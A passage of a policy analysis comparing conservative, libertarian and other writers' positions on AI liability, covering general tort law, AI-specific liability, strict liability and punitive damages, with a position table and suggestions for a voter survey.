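The administration still preferred existing law, although Eastland found legal experts who doubted it was strong enough. On October 9 the White House's new AI task force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. A duty to report every incident is a form of regulation, even when officials present it as part of a liability policy.

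Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. They are preparing bills on company liability and on mandatory independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A free-market legislator who wants liability instead of regulation may have to vote on a package that contains both.

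### Where the writers stand

The table compares free-market writers and officials with Hawley and with the two people who proposed the most demanding forms of liability. An empty cell means the question is unresolved.

| | General tort law | AI-specific liability | Strict liability | Punitive damages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer, R Street | Yes | | | | His 2023 study, as relayed by Reason |
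| Kevin Frazier | In part | No | Critical of S 358 | | R Street essay; AI Frontiers on S 358 |
| Gregory Dickinson | Yes | Mostly no | | | *Law Proofing the Future* |
| Daniel Lyons, American Enterprise Institute | Yes | No | | | *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* |
| Jack Solowey, Cato | Yes | Not for users' securities violations | Not for AI providers | | His article in The Regulatory Review |
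| Dean Ball | Yes, except for misuse of certified models | | No | | Ball's draft statute; his private governance paper on misuse; Hyperdimensional on strict liability |
| Reason | Yes | Not the AI LEAD Act | | | Its 2023 article; Reason on the act |
| Scott Bessent and David Sacks | Yes | | | | Eastland |
| Joe Lonsdale | Yes | | Yes, if taken literally | | Marcus |
| Josh Hawley | Yes | Yes | For some defects | | Office of Senator Josh Hawley; Barnes & Thornburg on strict liability |
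| Robin Hanson | | Yes | Yes | Yes, by formula | *Foom Liability* |
| Gabriel Weil | Yes, but not enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | His 2024 articles; Weil on S 358 |

Support is widest for existing law and shrinks as proposals demand more. Lyons and Dickinson are consistent, since they never asked for more than general law. Lonsdale's statement is the hardest to interpret. He may have meant only that companies should pay when they are at fault, in which case he agrees with Thierer. His view of a bill like Trahan's would settle the question. Only Hanson and Weil support the larger damage awards that would make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

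These are the positions of a few writers and politicians, and conservative or libertarian voters may think differently. To test whether the liability argument persuades them, a good survey would give some respondents the case for lawsuits and others the case for a regulator, then ask everyone about the same bill. It should also say how large damages could be, because "companies should pay for the harm they cause" is easier to agree with than a $2 billion award to 100 patients.
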